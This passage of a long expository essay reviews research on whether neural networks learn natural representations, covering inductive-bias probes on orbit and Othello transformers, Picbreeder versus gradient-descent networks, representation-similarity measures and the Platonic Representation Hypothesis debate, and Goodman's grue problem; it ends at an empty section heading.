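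The usual approach would be to look for the state in the representation with a linear readout. They see two problems with this. If a readout works for several different sets of variables, its success doesn't show which set the network uses. The result also depends on how the experimenter records the state. In the board game Othello, for example, labeling the pieces "black" and "white" gives a different result from labeling them "mine" and "theirs".

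They therefore examined how the network learns something new. Their inductive-bias probe works as follows:

1. Choose a candidate state, such as the Newtonian one.
2. Make up a small task whose answers depend only on that state. For the orbits, each answer was a randomly chosen linear function of the state, and each task had 100 examples.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the pretrained network on those examples.
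4. Record the copy's answers for a fixed set of other inputs.
5. Repeat this for 100 such tasks, starting from the original network each time.
6. For each pair of inputs, measure how similar the answers are across the 100 copies.
7. Do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input, and compare the two sets of similarities.

The probe checks whether inputs that are alike in the chosen state get similar answers, and whether inputs that differ in it get different ones. It does not score individual answers as right or wrong, because many functions of the state fit 100 examples. A network that gave the same answer to every input would do well on the first check and badly on the second.

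The orbit transformer often gave similar answers for orbits with very different states and different answers for orbits with similar states. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. Its predictions were poor even for our own solar system, where it had 1% of the true forces as training examples. They also had it predict the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, and used a program to search for a formula that fit its answers. The program returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When given the oracle's answers instead, the program recovered the true law, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², every time.

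The strange formulas mainly confirm that the transformer's predictions were bad, because a formula search returns some formula for any set of bad predictions. They don't show that the transformer contains five odd laws of gravity.

### Boards and legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to networks trained on lists of Othello moves, with the board as the candidate state. The transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, it scored 0.70 for treating move lists that lead to the same board alike, and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer that learned the same small tasks from random initial weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, training on 20 million games had not made the network better at treating move lists according to the boards they produce.

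Yet the pretrained transformer was far better at new tasks about the board. It judged which colour had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, against 75.4% for the one that started from random weights. Vafa and colleagues write that networks with better probe scores transfer better, and report correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, but without signs. Their combined score divides the first measure by one minus the second, so higher is better. The values in their tables give correlations between this score and accuracy of −0.48 for the task about colours and −0.96 for a similar task about the edge squares, which means that networks with better scores tended to do worse. It is therefore unclear how a low probe score relates to a network's usefulness on other tasks.

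Their explanation of the Othello result is more convincing. Two different boards can allow the same next moves, and telling them apart does little to help a network predict moves. The transformer scored 0.46 at telling such boards apart and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. Networks fine-tuned to reconstruct the board also often got some squares wrong but the set of legal moves right. The networks may therefore organise games by their legal next moves, a variable that suits the training task but isn't the first one a person looking at the board would name. This fits the suggestion in the 2015 thread that naturalness depends partly on the task.

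### Kepler's variables or Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of the orbit transformer's failure to how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. Every token starts with a random vector, so two neighbouring positions are initially as unrelated as two distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that, in the published model, the best linear readout of a coordinate from these vectors had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate positions, a network can hardly compute distances, let alone a force that depends on the square of the distance.

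The researchers trained new transformers on a simpler world with one planet and one sun, giving the positions as ordinary numbers. Small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding noise to the positions during training taught the transformers to correct these errors, and ordinary numbers then gave better predictions than tokens.

The variables the networks learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With the last 100 positions, a linear readout recovered the shape and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian, since Kepler described orbits as ellipses, and the second Newtonian.

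The researchers regard Newton's variables as real understanding and Kepler's as curve fitting, and they speculate that only Newton's would carry over to radically new situations. Their own results give some reason to doubt this, since the Keplerian network made better long-range predictions, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Both sets of variables also describe the orbit correctly. The sun's mass is fixed in this world, so a planet's position and velocity determine both its whole ellipse and the force on it. The two networks differ mostly in which of these is easy to read out. Under a test that accepts only forces, the Keplerian network would count as unnatural, although astronomers used ellipses for decades before Newton explained them.

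### Two networks that draw the same skull

The networks in the orbit experiments differed in the inputs they received and in how well they predicted. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) instead compared networks with practically the same output for every possible input. Each network draws a single picture by taking the coordinates of a pixel and returning its colour, so the complete picture shows everything the network can do. The activity of each hidden unit over all pixels also forms a picture, so researchers can look at the whole representation.

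One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Visitors chose the ones they liked from 15 at a time, and the program made altered copies of the networks that generated them. The networks started small and grew, because the program could add units and connections as well as change weights. Visitors didn't have to aim for a particular picture, and researchers call this open-ended search. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the resulting network as an ordinary layered one without changing its computation. They then gave a second network the same layers and random starting weights, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the picture.

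They call the gradient-descent representations "fractured" and "entangled". A representation is fractured if it splits one concept, such as the symmetry of a face, into separate pieces that do the same job in different places. It is entangled if things that should vary separately affect each other. The opposite is a "unified factored representation", which computes each regularity once and keeps independent regularities separate.

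Two tiny networks can illustrate fracture. Suppose a picture's brightness at horizontal position x should be |x|, the distance from the middle. One network computes |x| in a single unit and multiplies it by a weight of 1. The other computes w₁max(0, x) + w₂max(0, −x) with both weights equal to 1. Both produce the same picture. Raising the weight to 1.5 in the first network brightens both halves, but raising w₁ to 1.5 in the second brightens only the right half.

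Kumar and colleagues judged the networks mostly by looking at the units' pictures and by changing weights one at a time. In the Picbreeder skull, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers, and some weights controlled recognisable properties such as how wide the mouth opened. The pictures from the copy's units looked like disorganised patchwork, and changing its weights distorted the skull and broke its symmetry.

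They also considered the objection behind the canonicality test, that a different basis might reveal order in the copy. The copy's principal components looked slightly more organised, but still far less so than the Picbreeder network. They then changed weights in random directions instead of along the units' axes, and the contrast between the two networks remained. Networks trained with ReLU alone also looked fractured, so the unusual mix of nonlinearities in these networks wasn't the cause.

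The evidence covers three pictures, a skull, a butterfly and an apple, chosen from the thousands that Picbreeder users discovered. The comparison has no numerical score, and the published examples are a selection, though Kumar and colleagues released every weight change for others to inspect. The comparison is also somewhat circular. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes Picbreeder as favouring networks in which changes produce variations that people find compelling. Users kept pictures partly because their altered descendants looked interesting, so it is not so surprising that changes to those networks make more sense to people than changes to copies that never went through this selection.

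The cause of the difference is also unclear, because the Picbreeder networks combined a different algorithm, a growing structure, human choices and no fixed target. Kumar and colleagues mention a 2011 experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm, when given target pictures instead of human choices, produced much larger networks than the originals. They take this as a hint that the fixed target matters more than the algorithm, and they don't claim that gradient descent must always cause fracture.

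The published responses have mostly refined the claim. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated Picbreeder with vision-language models instead of people choosing the pictures. When the weights of a resulting skull network were changed, the picture changed fairly smoothly, and most of the altered pictures still looked like skulls. But the network's units did not correspond neatly to features such as eyes or a mouth. The paper names two confounding factors: evolution differs from gradient descent on a fixed structure, and its skull was not the same picture as the original. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent finds well-structured solutions for some combinations of depth and connectivity. If that holds up, the architecture is partly responsible for the fractured skull. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) accepts the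 original judgement of the butterfly networks and builds on it.

The step from skulls to language models is much more speculative. Kumar and colleagues cite GPT-3, which correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed each time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. They reply that a network can behave perfectly and still be fractured, as the copied skull does. That is fair, but it means that mistakes count as evidence of fracture while correct answers don't count against it. Only examining the model's internals could show whether it is fractured.

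### Easy features take up most of the space

Examining a network's internals has its own difficulties. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments from 2024 in which small networks had to report two properties of a string of zeros and ones. A linear function could compute the easy property, but the hard one needed a highly nonlinear function. The networks learned to report both without mistakes on new strings. The last layer before the output served the same purpose for both properties, since the linear readout only had to separate "yes" from "no".

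Even so, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one about 5%. A tenfold difference in variance means that the easy property moves the representation roughly three times as far as the hard one. If they move it in different directions, a linear readout can still recover both without error, but a plot of the directions of greatest variance will show clear clusters for the easy property and little trace of the hard one. Single units were misleading in the same way, because more of them responded to the easy property, and even units that carried information about the hard one tended to respond more strongly to the easy one.

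Simple features take up more of the representation partly because networks usually learn them first. When the researchers trained a network on the hard property before the easy one, the difference between the two shrank. Features that were more common in the data also took up more of the representation.

A hard feature can also have several representations that no function can convert into one another. Suppose the feature is "exactly one of A and B is on". One network could compute it by adding a unit for "A but not B" to a unit for "B but not A". Another could subtract a unit for "A and B" from a unit for "A or B". Both get the right answer, but the first network's units have the same values when both inputs are off as when both are on, and the second's have the same values for A alone as for B alone. Each therefore loses information that the other keeps. In a large layer, a network can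 mix such solutions, which spreads the feature thinly over many directions.

This affects several methods researchers use to look for natural features. In comparisons based on distances between representations, a network that computed both properties looked very similar to one that computed only the easy property. A sparse autoencoder minimises squared error, and reconstructing a feature with small variance reduces that error only slightly, however much the network depends on the feature. Lampinen and colleagues mention an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers. The computer's internal values can look like noise even though the decrypted answers are correct.

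Researchers have found similar biases in transformers and image networks, though mainly in controlled tasks. A feature may stand out only because it was easy to learn, common in the training data or learned early. To find out whether the network uses a weaker feature, researchers have to change that feature and see whether the output changes, as in the tests of causal abstraction.

### The experimenter's choice of variables

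Most of these networks are tiny compared with current language models, and their worlds contain a handful of variables. Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of the force experiment on three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions with ten values of the force and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor, but the prompt never said that the values were forces, and the researchers could not fine-tune these models or run the full probe on them.

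Researchers using a larger world would still have to decide which variables are the true ones, as with the disc whose size and brightness could be rotated. For example, one of Schott and colleagues' collections contains artificial faces whose "true" factors, such as age and smiling, come from directions inside another trained neural network, and so are themselves part of a learned representation.

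The choice of variables can change whether a test requires extrapolation. Suppose an object's horizontal and vertical positions both run from 0 to 1, and training leaves out the corner where both are above 0.7. Training still includes every value of each coordinate, so the corner tests only new combinations. But if we describe the same positions by angle and distance from the origin, part of the test is extrapolation, because training distances reach only 1.22, at (1, 0.7) and (0.7, 1), while distances in the corner reach 1.41. The pictures are the same in both cases, and nothing in them makes either description the correct one.

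Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that the experimenter must propose a state for their probe to test. The probe can show that a network does not organise its data by that state, but it can't find the state the network does use. The researchers could test legal moves as an alternative to the Othello board only because somebody thought of it. A network that used good but unfamiliar variables would fail every test until someone guessed what they were.

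## Comparisons between independently trained networks

Experimenters can compare networks with each other without first listing the true variables, as they must when checking a network against those variables. If learners with different starting weights, designs and training data all arrive at the same representation, that representation could count as natural even if nobody has a name for what it encodes. Researchers call this agreement convergence. The 2015 list did not include convergence, although Sotala's hypothesis that each kind of data has a best organisation implies that good learners should converge.

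The test relies on accidental agreement being unlikely. There are countless ways to represent photographs of leopards and sofas, so if two networks arrive at the same one, something must have led both of them there. The obvious candidate is the structure of the world that the photographs show. But agreement can also come from a shared architecture, shared data or a shared bias. Most networks use one of a few architectures and optimisers, and their training data overlap. Even a language model and a vision model with no file in common have both learned from what people chose to write about and photograph.

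### What each measure ignores

Two separately trained networks never produce identical activations, so a researcher has to decide which differences to ignore. In the leopard-and-sofa network, replacing h₁ and h₂ with their sum and difference gives a copy that behaves identically. The copy differs from the original if we match single units, because none of its units responds to spots alone. But the two are the same if we compare distances between activations and ignore overall scale, because the change multiplies every distance by about 1.41.

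| Measure | What it compares | Changes it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Unit matching | Each unit with the most similar unit in the other network | Reordering, shifting and rescaling of units |
| Linear regression | Each unit with the best weighted sum of the other network's units | Any invertible linear transformation of the predicting network |
| Centred kernel alignment (CKA) | The similarities between all pairs of inputs | Rotations, shifts and changes of overall scale |
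| Mutual nearest neighbours | The k inputs closest to each input | Any change that leaves those neighbours the same |
| Linear stitching | How well one network's upper layers work on the other's lower layers | Invertible linear transformations, and anything the upper layers don't need |

For two representations φ and σ, linear CKA is

CKA(φ, σ) = ‖Cov(φ, σ)‖² / (‖Cov(φ)‖ · ‖Cov(σ)‖),

where Cov(φ, σ) is the table of covariances between the units of φ and those of σ, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose φ has two uncorrelated units of variance 1, and σ is a copy whose second unit is ten times as large. The numerator is 1 + 100 = 101 and the denominator about 141.4, so CKA is 0.71. Linear regression would still predict each network perfectly from the other.

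Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) criticise CKA in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* for reacting to differences that don't matter and missing some that do. Appending 1,000 units of random noise to a layer of 500 uncorrelated units with the same variance lowers its CKA with the original layer to 0.58, although the useful part has not changed. Shuffling the pixels of every picture in the same way destroys the spatial layout but doesn't affect CKA, because it preserves all distances.

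Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is simpler than centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each input, we list the k closest inputs in each network and compute the fraction that appear on both lists. If three of ten neighbours are on both lists, the score for that input is 0.3. Squaring every distance would not change the lists, though it could lower CKA.

The choice of measure therefore determines which transformations count as harmless, which was also the issue in the debate over canonicality. Linear regression can't distinguish a unit that responds to spots from a random mixture of units, so claims about single units require unit matching, as in the experiments on axes in networks and brains.

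### Stitching two networks together

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 to test whether one network can work with another's representation. Bansal and colleagues extended it. The procedure is as follows:

1. Take two trained networks, A and B, and freeze them.
2. Connect B's lower layers to A's upper layers through a new, simple layer, usually a linear one.
3. Train only the new layer, on A's task.
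4. Subtract A's own error from the error of the stitched network. The difference is the stitching penalty.

The choice of new layer again determines which changes are harmless. A layer that can only reorder units can correct only for a different order, while a linear layer can correct for any invertible linear transformation.

Bansal and colleagues contrast two extreme possibilities. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every network's internals are incompatible with those of all others. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike, all successful networks learn roughly the same representation. Their results favour the second. CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random starting weights could be stitched at every layer with a penalty of at most about 3 percentage points. For ImageNet networks trained with and without labels, the penalty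 was at most about 5 points. CKA was inconsistent in the same comparisons and sometimes close to zero for networks that differed only in their starting weights. Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another, which a symmetric measure can't. For example, replacing a weaker network's lower layers with ones trained on more data improved its performance.

A sufficiently powerful stitching layer could learn the task by itself. To test this, Bansal and colleagues stitched the lower layers of an untrained network to a trained one. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, so the linear stitching layer was not learning most of the task itself. When they fine-tuned all the upper layers instead, the test could fail to distinguish a trained network from a random one.

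Stitching is a weaker test near the output. If only a linear readout remains of network A, the linear stitching layer and that readout together form another linear readout. A low penalty then shows only that B's representation separates the classes linearly, which is true of any good classifier of this kind. Stitching at earlier layers is a harder test because several of A's nonlinear layers still have to process B's transformed representation. Lenc and Vedaldi found early layers more interchangeable than later ones, even between a network trained on ImageNet and one trained on photographs of places. However, Bansal and colleagues mostly stitched together networks with the same or similar architectures, which could explain part of their success.

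### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claim that networks become more alike as they become more capable, and that they are approaching a statistical model of the reality that produced their data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. On this view, photographs and captions are different shadows of the same events, so a network that models either well enough must come to model the events.

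They give several reasons to expect this. Each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a few. Cao and Yamins had earlier called this the contravariance principle, and Yamins and Nayebi's theorems are based on it. Larger networks can also compute more functions, so the best solution is more likely to be one that all of them can compute.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with different architectures, objectives and training data. They grouped the models by performance on a set of transfer tasks, and models in the better-performing groups agreed more with each other about which images were nearest neighbours. They then gave vision models images from Wikipedia, gave language models the captions, and checked whether both kinds of model gave each image-caption pair the same neighbours. Language models that were better at predicting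 text agreed more with the vision models. Language models that agreed more with DINOv2, a vision model, also did better on tests of common sense and arithmetic.

CLIP, which learns from captions, had representations more similar to those of language models than other vision models did. The similarity fell after CLIP was fine-tuned on ImageNet labels. This fits Kornblith and colleagues' finding that training objectives can improve ImageNet accuracy while discarding differences between images of the same class.

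The agreement is modest despite the striking trend. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.135 between DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA on 1,024 image–caption pairs with k = 10, which means that the two models share, on average, between one and two of an input's ten nearest neighbours.

Convergence between networks also doesn't by itself show that they reflect reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes the hypothesis as attributing convergence to one underlying reality rather than to technical properties of the models or their training. Neighbour overlap alone can't show which of these causes is responsible. People choose what Wikipedia's images show and what its captions mention, so two models could agree because both have learned human categories. Huh and colleagues themselves note that differences between senses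 may limit convergence, since touch can reveal an object's shape but not its colour.

### Agreement expected by chance

A model can also score higher just because it is larger. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) traces this to the networks' width and depth.

Width affects CKA because unrelated units have small accidental covariances when the number of inputs is limited. CKA squares these covariances, so they add up instead of cancelling, and wider layers have more of them. For example, two layers that each consist of 1,000 units of independent random noise have a CKA of about 0.5 when compared on 1,000 inputs.

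Researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons and two 40-layer models give 1,600, so the deeper pair has more chances to score high by luck.

Neighbour overlap is much less sensitive to width. If two networks' representations of the same n inputs are unrelated, each of an input's k nearest neighbours in one network has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being among its k nearest neighbours in the other. The expected overlap, as a fraction of k, is therefore k/(n − 1), regardless of the number of units. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, it is 10/999, or about 0.01, so the two sets of neighbours share an average of 0.1 inputs.

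Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by calibrating each score against chance. They shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, recalculated the highest score over all layer pairs, and repeated this a few hundred times. They set a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded, then rescaled the original scores so that the threshold became 0 and a perfect score stayed at 1. For example, with a threshold of 0.50, a raw score of 0.60 becomes (0.60 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.20.

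They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. The table shows how strongly each score correlates with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA corrected for bias | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

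The trend in neighbour overlap remained almost unchanged, but the trend in CKA largely disappeared. All 204 pairs still showed significantly more agreement than chance on both kinds of measure. When Gröger and colleagues used a version of CKA that depends on the exact distances between very close inputs, they found hardly any agreement beyond chance. The models therefore seem to agree on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the exact distances between them.

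Gröger and colleagues propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, which holds that as networks become more capable, they converge on which inputs they represent as close neighbours. They present this as a refinement, because two networks that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours, while the reverse need not hold.

### The dispute over calibration

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the calibration itself may have removed the trend in CKA. A layer's chance level depends on how many directions its variance is spread over, which varies by layer. After shuffling, the highest score tends to come from the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be those where the models really agree.

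Suppose the best-matching layers of a vision model and a small language model have a CKA of 0.50, and the best-matching layers of the same vision model and a larger language model have a CKA of 0.60. If the highest chance level across all layer pairs is 0.10 for the small language model and 0.35 for the larger one, the calibrated scores are 0.44 and 0.38. The small model now scores higher, even if the chance level at the best-matching layers is the same for both.

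In four families of language models, the calibration threshold followed the highest chance level. After calibration, the correlation between model size and CKA fell from 0.89 to −0.02 for BLOOMZ, from 0.68 to −0.85 for LLaMA-1 and from 0.88 to 0.18 for OpenLLaMA. For Pythia it hardly changed, from 0.93 to 0.89, although the researchers had registered a prediction that it would drop. When they chose the layers in advance, using either the middle or the last layer of each model, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign in all four families. Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

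Shi and colleagues' results don't restore support for the stronger hypothesis. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each in this experiment, too few for a statistically significant trend. Shi and colleagues predicted that calibrating each pair of layers separately before taking the highest score would avoid the problem they describe, but this also reversed the trend for LLaMA-1. Calibration removed the trend in bias-corrected CKA in Gröger and colleagues' experiment, but shifted it by at most 0.06 when Shi and colleagues measured trends within single families of models.

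The trend in neighbour overlap is not entirely reliable either. Huh and colleagues clip extreme values before they compare representations. Removing this step changed the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. Clipping may matter so much because a few very large coordinates, like those that training with Adam produces in transformers, could otherwise dominate the distances.

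### Close neighbours and exact distances

Koepke and colleagues question how much neighbour overlap shows when it is measured on only about a thousand image-caption pairs. If the set contains few other cars, both models may list the same ones as neighbours of a car photograph because nothing closer is available. With millions of pairs, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make of car, so the neighbours differ even though both are sensible matches.

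The overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 on 1,024 pairs to 0.008 on 15 million, with k = 10 in both cases. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two vision models, stayed about as similar. Koepke and colleagues also found that the trend with language-model quality levels off for recent models. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details within them differently.

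Shi and colleagues reply that comparing a fixed number of neighbours tests agreement at a finer scale as the set grows. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of about a thousand inputs but less than a millionth of 15 million. When the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the set, the overlap stays fairly stable, as Koepke and colleagues had also found. This explains why the overlap falls when the number is fixed, but the size of the fall still depends on which models are compared. In Shi and colleagues' own experiment, enlarging the set from 256 to 16,384 images reduced the typical overlap between vision and language models from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap between copies of one Pythia model trained from different seeds hardly changed, so models can agree at a fine scale, although vision and language models mostly don't.

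In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that the earlier comparison mixed up two distinctions. Nearest-neighbour measures are local and ignore exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two distinctions, they used a global measure that ignores exact distances. They built each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counted the links that two models share.

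They also made versions of both measures that require distances to agree. Each shared link receives the weight exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂|/τ), where d₁ and d₂ are its rescaled lengths in the two models and τ sets the tolerance. If one length is twice the other, the weight is 0.5 at τ = 1 and practically zero at τ = 0.01. After calibration, neighbour overlap and tree overlap generally rose with the models' capability, but both trends flattened as the tolerance shrank. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those inputs are.

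The global half of this conclusion is doubtful because the minimum spanning tree mostly measures the same local agreement. The tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models. The remaining links matched more often than chance would predict, but the study did not establish a trend with model size.

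Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why networks can agree on which objects are neighbours but not on the distances between them. In their account, models share a list of attributes for each object, such as "spotted", "animal" and "four legs" for a leopard. Each model represents an object as the sum of its attributes' directions, weighted by how important each attribute is in that model, plus some noise. Two objects with many attributes in common will be close in any good model, but their exact distance depends on that model's weights, directions and noise.

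In support of this account, Bangachev and colleagues found that the features sparse autoencoders extract often agree more across models than the original representations do. Language models and text-embedding models also agreed more on common words than on rare ones, as expected if more training examples reduce noise. If the account is right, the natural part of a representation is the set of attributes, and the geometry is partly a by-product. But sparse autoencoders' dictionaries vary between training runs, so the greater agreement between their features does not yet identify a unique list of attributes.

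*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports closer agreement when it compares the directions that most increase a model's tendency to produce each word or class, rather than the representations of inputs. In vision and language models, these sets of directions mostly match after a rotation, which preserves the distances between directions. The rotation also works for words that were not used to fit it, which helps rule out the spurious matches that flexible maps can produce. Adding a word's rotated vector to one region of an image inside a vision–language model changed which object the model reported there. The shared directions therefore affect behaviour, although a vision–language model is not fully independent of a language model because it has also learned from text.

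### Agreement without shared knowledge

Untrained networks provide the simplest check on whether agreement comes from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. Pairs of trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, compared with 0.864 for pairs with random weights. Since the random models have learned nothing, their similarity must come from the architecture, the shared inputs or the measure itself.

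CKA itself probably accounts for part of the result, because the layers of such models typically have thousands of units and there were only 800 problems. Gröger and colleagues fed the same inputs to unrelated random networks and found that raw CKA rose with width while the calibrated score stayed at zero. The result still shows that a raw CKA of 0.6 between trained models is not evidence of shared knowledge without a comparison of this kind, but it doesn't show that training makes models less similar.

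Usama and Chang also found higher CKA on problems that most models got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), though mathematics was an exception. If the models' representations were similar because they captured the same reality, we would expect them to be most similar on problems the models solve. Similarity was also much higher in the layers before a readout could predict whether the answer would be correct (0.875) than in later layers (0.274). Usama and Chang take this to mean that the models share ways of processing input more than ways of reasoning.

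Shi and colleagues showed that a training choice can also create convergence. They used linear autoencoders, which compress an input with one matrix and rebuild it with another, and trained many copies from different starting weights and on different samples. Without regularisation, none of 48 pairs came within 0.01 of a perfect CKA at any sample size, and none of 500 pairs did in the infinite-data limit. With a penalty on the sum of squared weights, the copies agreed reliably from 4,096 examples onwards. From that size, copies trained with or without the penalty agreed on what a linear readout could compute, so the penalty was needed only to make the distances between encoded inputs agree.

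## Attempts at a definition

The tests so far measure properties that a natural representation ought to have. A definition would also have to distinguish the natural description from all the others that fit the same data. Philosophers met this problem long before anyone raised it about neural networks, and their best-known example concerns the colour of emeralds.

### Green and grue

Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" in the mid-twentieth century. An object is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before a chosen future date, such as 1 January 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. "Bleen" means the same with the colours exchanged. Every emerald examined so far is green and therefore also grue. Those emeralds support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the first rule implies that an emerald first examined in 2060 will be green, and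 the second implies that it will be blue.

Whether a colour word needs a date in its definition depends on which words the definition starts from. We need a date to define "grue" in terms of "green" and "blue", but someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "examined before 2050 and grue, or otherwise bleen", and could call our word artificial for the same reason. Let c be 1 for green objects and 0 for blue ones, and let s be 0 for objects examined before the date and 1 for the rest. Then g, which is 1 for grue objects, equals c when s = 0 and 1 − c when s = 1. Applying the same rule to g gives c again. The pairs (c, s) and (g, s) therefore contain the same information, and logic alone gives no reason to treat either pair as basic.

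Changing the axes in the leopard-and-sofa network did no harm if the readout changed to match. Grue is a greater problem because learners usually prefer rules that are simple in the coordinates they start with. For a learner whose units record g and s, "all emeralds are grue" is the simpler rule, so it would expect an emerald found in 2060 to be blue. The choice of coordinates can therefore change what a learner predicts next, even when it makes no difference to the data already seen.

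Norton (2006), in *How the formal equivalence of grue and green defeats what is new*, objects that Goodman's argument depends on a perfect symmetry between the two vocabularies, and that this dependence defeats what was supposed to be new about the riddle. Networks help to show why the objection has some force. If two descriptions are symmetrical in every respect, they may differ only in notation, like a network and its rotated copy. If something breaks the symmetry, a learner can use it. A detector for green light needs only a filter, for instance, while a detector for grue also needs a calendar. (A defender of grue would reply that the filter "stays the same" only in our vocabulary.)

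### Counting shared properties

Satosi Watanabe made a similar point by counting in his "ugly duckling" theorem of 1969. Given a leopard, a house cat and a sofa, there are 2³ = 8 properties if every subset of the three counts as a property.

| Objects that have the property | A possible name for it |
|---|---|
| None | Is a dragon |
| Leopard | Has spots |
| Cat | Is a pet |
| Sofa | Has cushions |
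| Leopard and cat | Is an animal |
| Leopard and sofa | Is too heavy to lift with one hand |
| Cat and sofa | Belongs in a living room |
| All three | Is a physical object |

The leopard and the cat share two properties, being animals and being physical objects. The leopard and the sofa also share two, as do the cat and the sofa. With n objects, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² properties, because each of the other n − 2 objects can have or lack a shared property. By this count, an ugly duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other.

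To get the usual judgements of similarity, we have to count some properties and ignore others, or give them different weights. If we use only a short list of basic properties, we still have to choose which properties are basic. With "animal" and "heavy", the cat is (1, 0), the sofa (0, 1) and the leopard (1, 1), so the cat and the sofa differ in both properties and the leopard differs from each in one. Suppose we replace "heavy" with "matched", which is 1 when the two original values are equal and 0 otherwise. This recoding is also invertible. The cat is still (1, 0) and the leopard (1, 1), but the sofa becomes (0, 0), which makes it closer to the cat than to the leopard.

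Comparing networks by distances or nearest neighbours faces the same difficulty. Each network's distances already reflect some weighting of properties, and the theorem gives no reason to think a learned weighting is the right one.

### Evolution, or a fact about the world

Goodman concluded that people favour "green" because the word is entrenched in the way they classify things and justify predictions. That habit could be a historical accident, so it gives only weak support for the preference.

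In 1969, W. V. O. Quine suggested that some groupings strike us as natural kinds because evolution shaped our sense of similarity, and that noticing green things helped our ancestors survive and reproduce in a way that noticing grue things would not have. This gives some reason to trust our sense of similarity for leopards, but much less for proteins or subatomic particles, which our ancestors never had to recognise. Quine expected sciences to gradually discard this inborn notion of similarity as they matured. It also doesn't follow from his argument that a network will share our groupings, because networks don't have our evolutionary history.

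Another answer is that grue is an unnatural property. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, lists this among three diagnoses of what is wrong with the word. The other two appeal to its mention of a particular time and to limits on how one may define a predicate. David Lewis developed the best-known version of the naturalness answer in 1983. On his view, there is a property for every possible class of things, but only a small minority are perfectly natural, and things that share these are really alike. He was willing to treat naturalness as primitive, with no definition in other terms. The perfectly natural properties are probably those of basic physics, such as mass and charge. Other properties are more natural the shorter their definitions in those terms, so green is more natural than grue.

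Lewis's answer makes naturalness a fact about the world that doesn't depend on an observer's eyesight or interests. But it is of little use to an experimenter, who would have to define "sofa" and "spotted" in terms of mass and charge and compare the lengths of the definitions, which nobody can do. It also doesn't help a commenter who has been asked to explain "natural" without using the word, because it leaves the term undefined.

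### Real patterns and artefacts

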